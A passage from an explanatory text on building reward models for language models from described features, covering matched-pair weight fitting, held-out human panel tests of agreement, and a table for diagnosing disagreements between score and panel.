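The developer would conclude that people dislike moral advice, and the language model would learn to remove advice that nobody minded. With a clean head, the slope would be zero. Fitting the weight to choices between matched pairs avoids the mistake even with the contaminated head. If the two versions differ only in the advice and people don't care about it, they will choose each version about half the time, and the fitted weight will be close to zero.

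### Comparing the total with direct judgments

All this assumes that a judgment is something like a sum of described features, which may be false. A joke can improve an answer about cocktails but ruin one about a funeral. Two sentences of moral advice may be welcome in a warm answer but irritating in a curt one, so no single penalty is right for both. Balagopalan and colleagues think that people judge violations as a whole, and Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

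Part of this objection applies only to fixed weights. Weights that vary by prompt can handle the joke, and a feature that multiplies two scores can handle advice in a curt answer. OpenAI's "ideal" feature multiplies scores in this way, so one serious fault brings the product close to zero. But a developer could keep adding features indefinitely and might still not capture some judgments.

A developer can test whether that matters for a particular reward. The developer sets aside, say, 400 pairs of responses that weren't used to fit the weights, and asks a panel which response in each pair is better. A second panel judges the same pairs, to show how much agreement is possible. If the second panel agrees with the first on 82% of pairs and the combined score matches the first panel's choice on 80%, the descriptions capture nearly everything the panels share. If the score matches on only 70%,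 something is missing. With 400 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The judgments have to come from people who didn't write the rules. Mu and colleagues checked their reward on held-out responses. With the largest grader, it ranked a faulty response above the ideal one in only 0.3% to 1.5% of comparisons, depending on the type of request. But they had used their own rules to define the ideal response, so the check shows only that the weights enforce those rules. Mu and colleagues needed the separate human evaluation to find out whether the chatbot behaved well.

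When the score and the panel disagree, the developer should read the pairs before changing any weights.

| What the developer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A head has described a response wrongly | Correct the head and leave its weight alone |
| The descriptions are right, but the quality matters more or less for this kind of request | Vary the weight by request, or add a feature for the combination |
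| The panel's reasons mention a quality that no head measures | Write a criterion for it and collect labels |
| The panel chose a wrong answer because it sounded confident | Keep the combined score |
| Nobody can say what the disagreements have in common | Add a head for overall judgment, with its own weight |

Because of the fourth case, agreement with the panel can't be the only goal. Direct judgments are subject to the same halo effects and misleading cues as other labels, so a developer who keeps adjusting the weights until every disagreement disappears will put those back into the reward. After any adjustment, the next test needs a fresh set of pairs.

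In the last case, some of the judgment can't be broken down into separate qualities. Mu and colleagues suggest the same split for essays, with rules for faults that are easy to detect, such as slang, and human preferences for qualities such as overall coherence. Approval is then an explicit part of the reward, and if the other heads have passed their tests, the developer can control how much approval counts by changing one weight.
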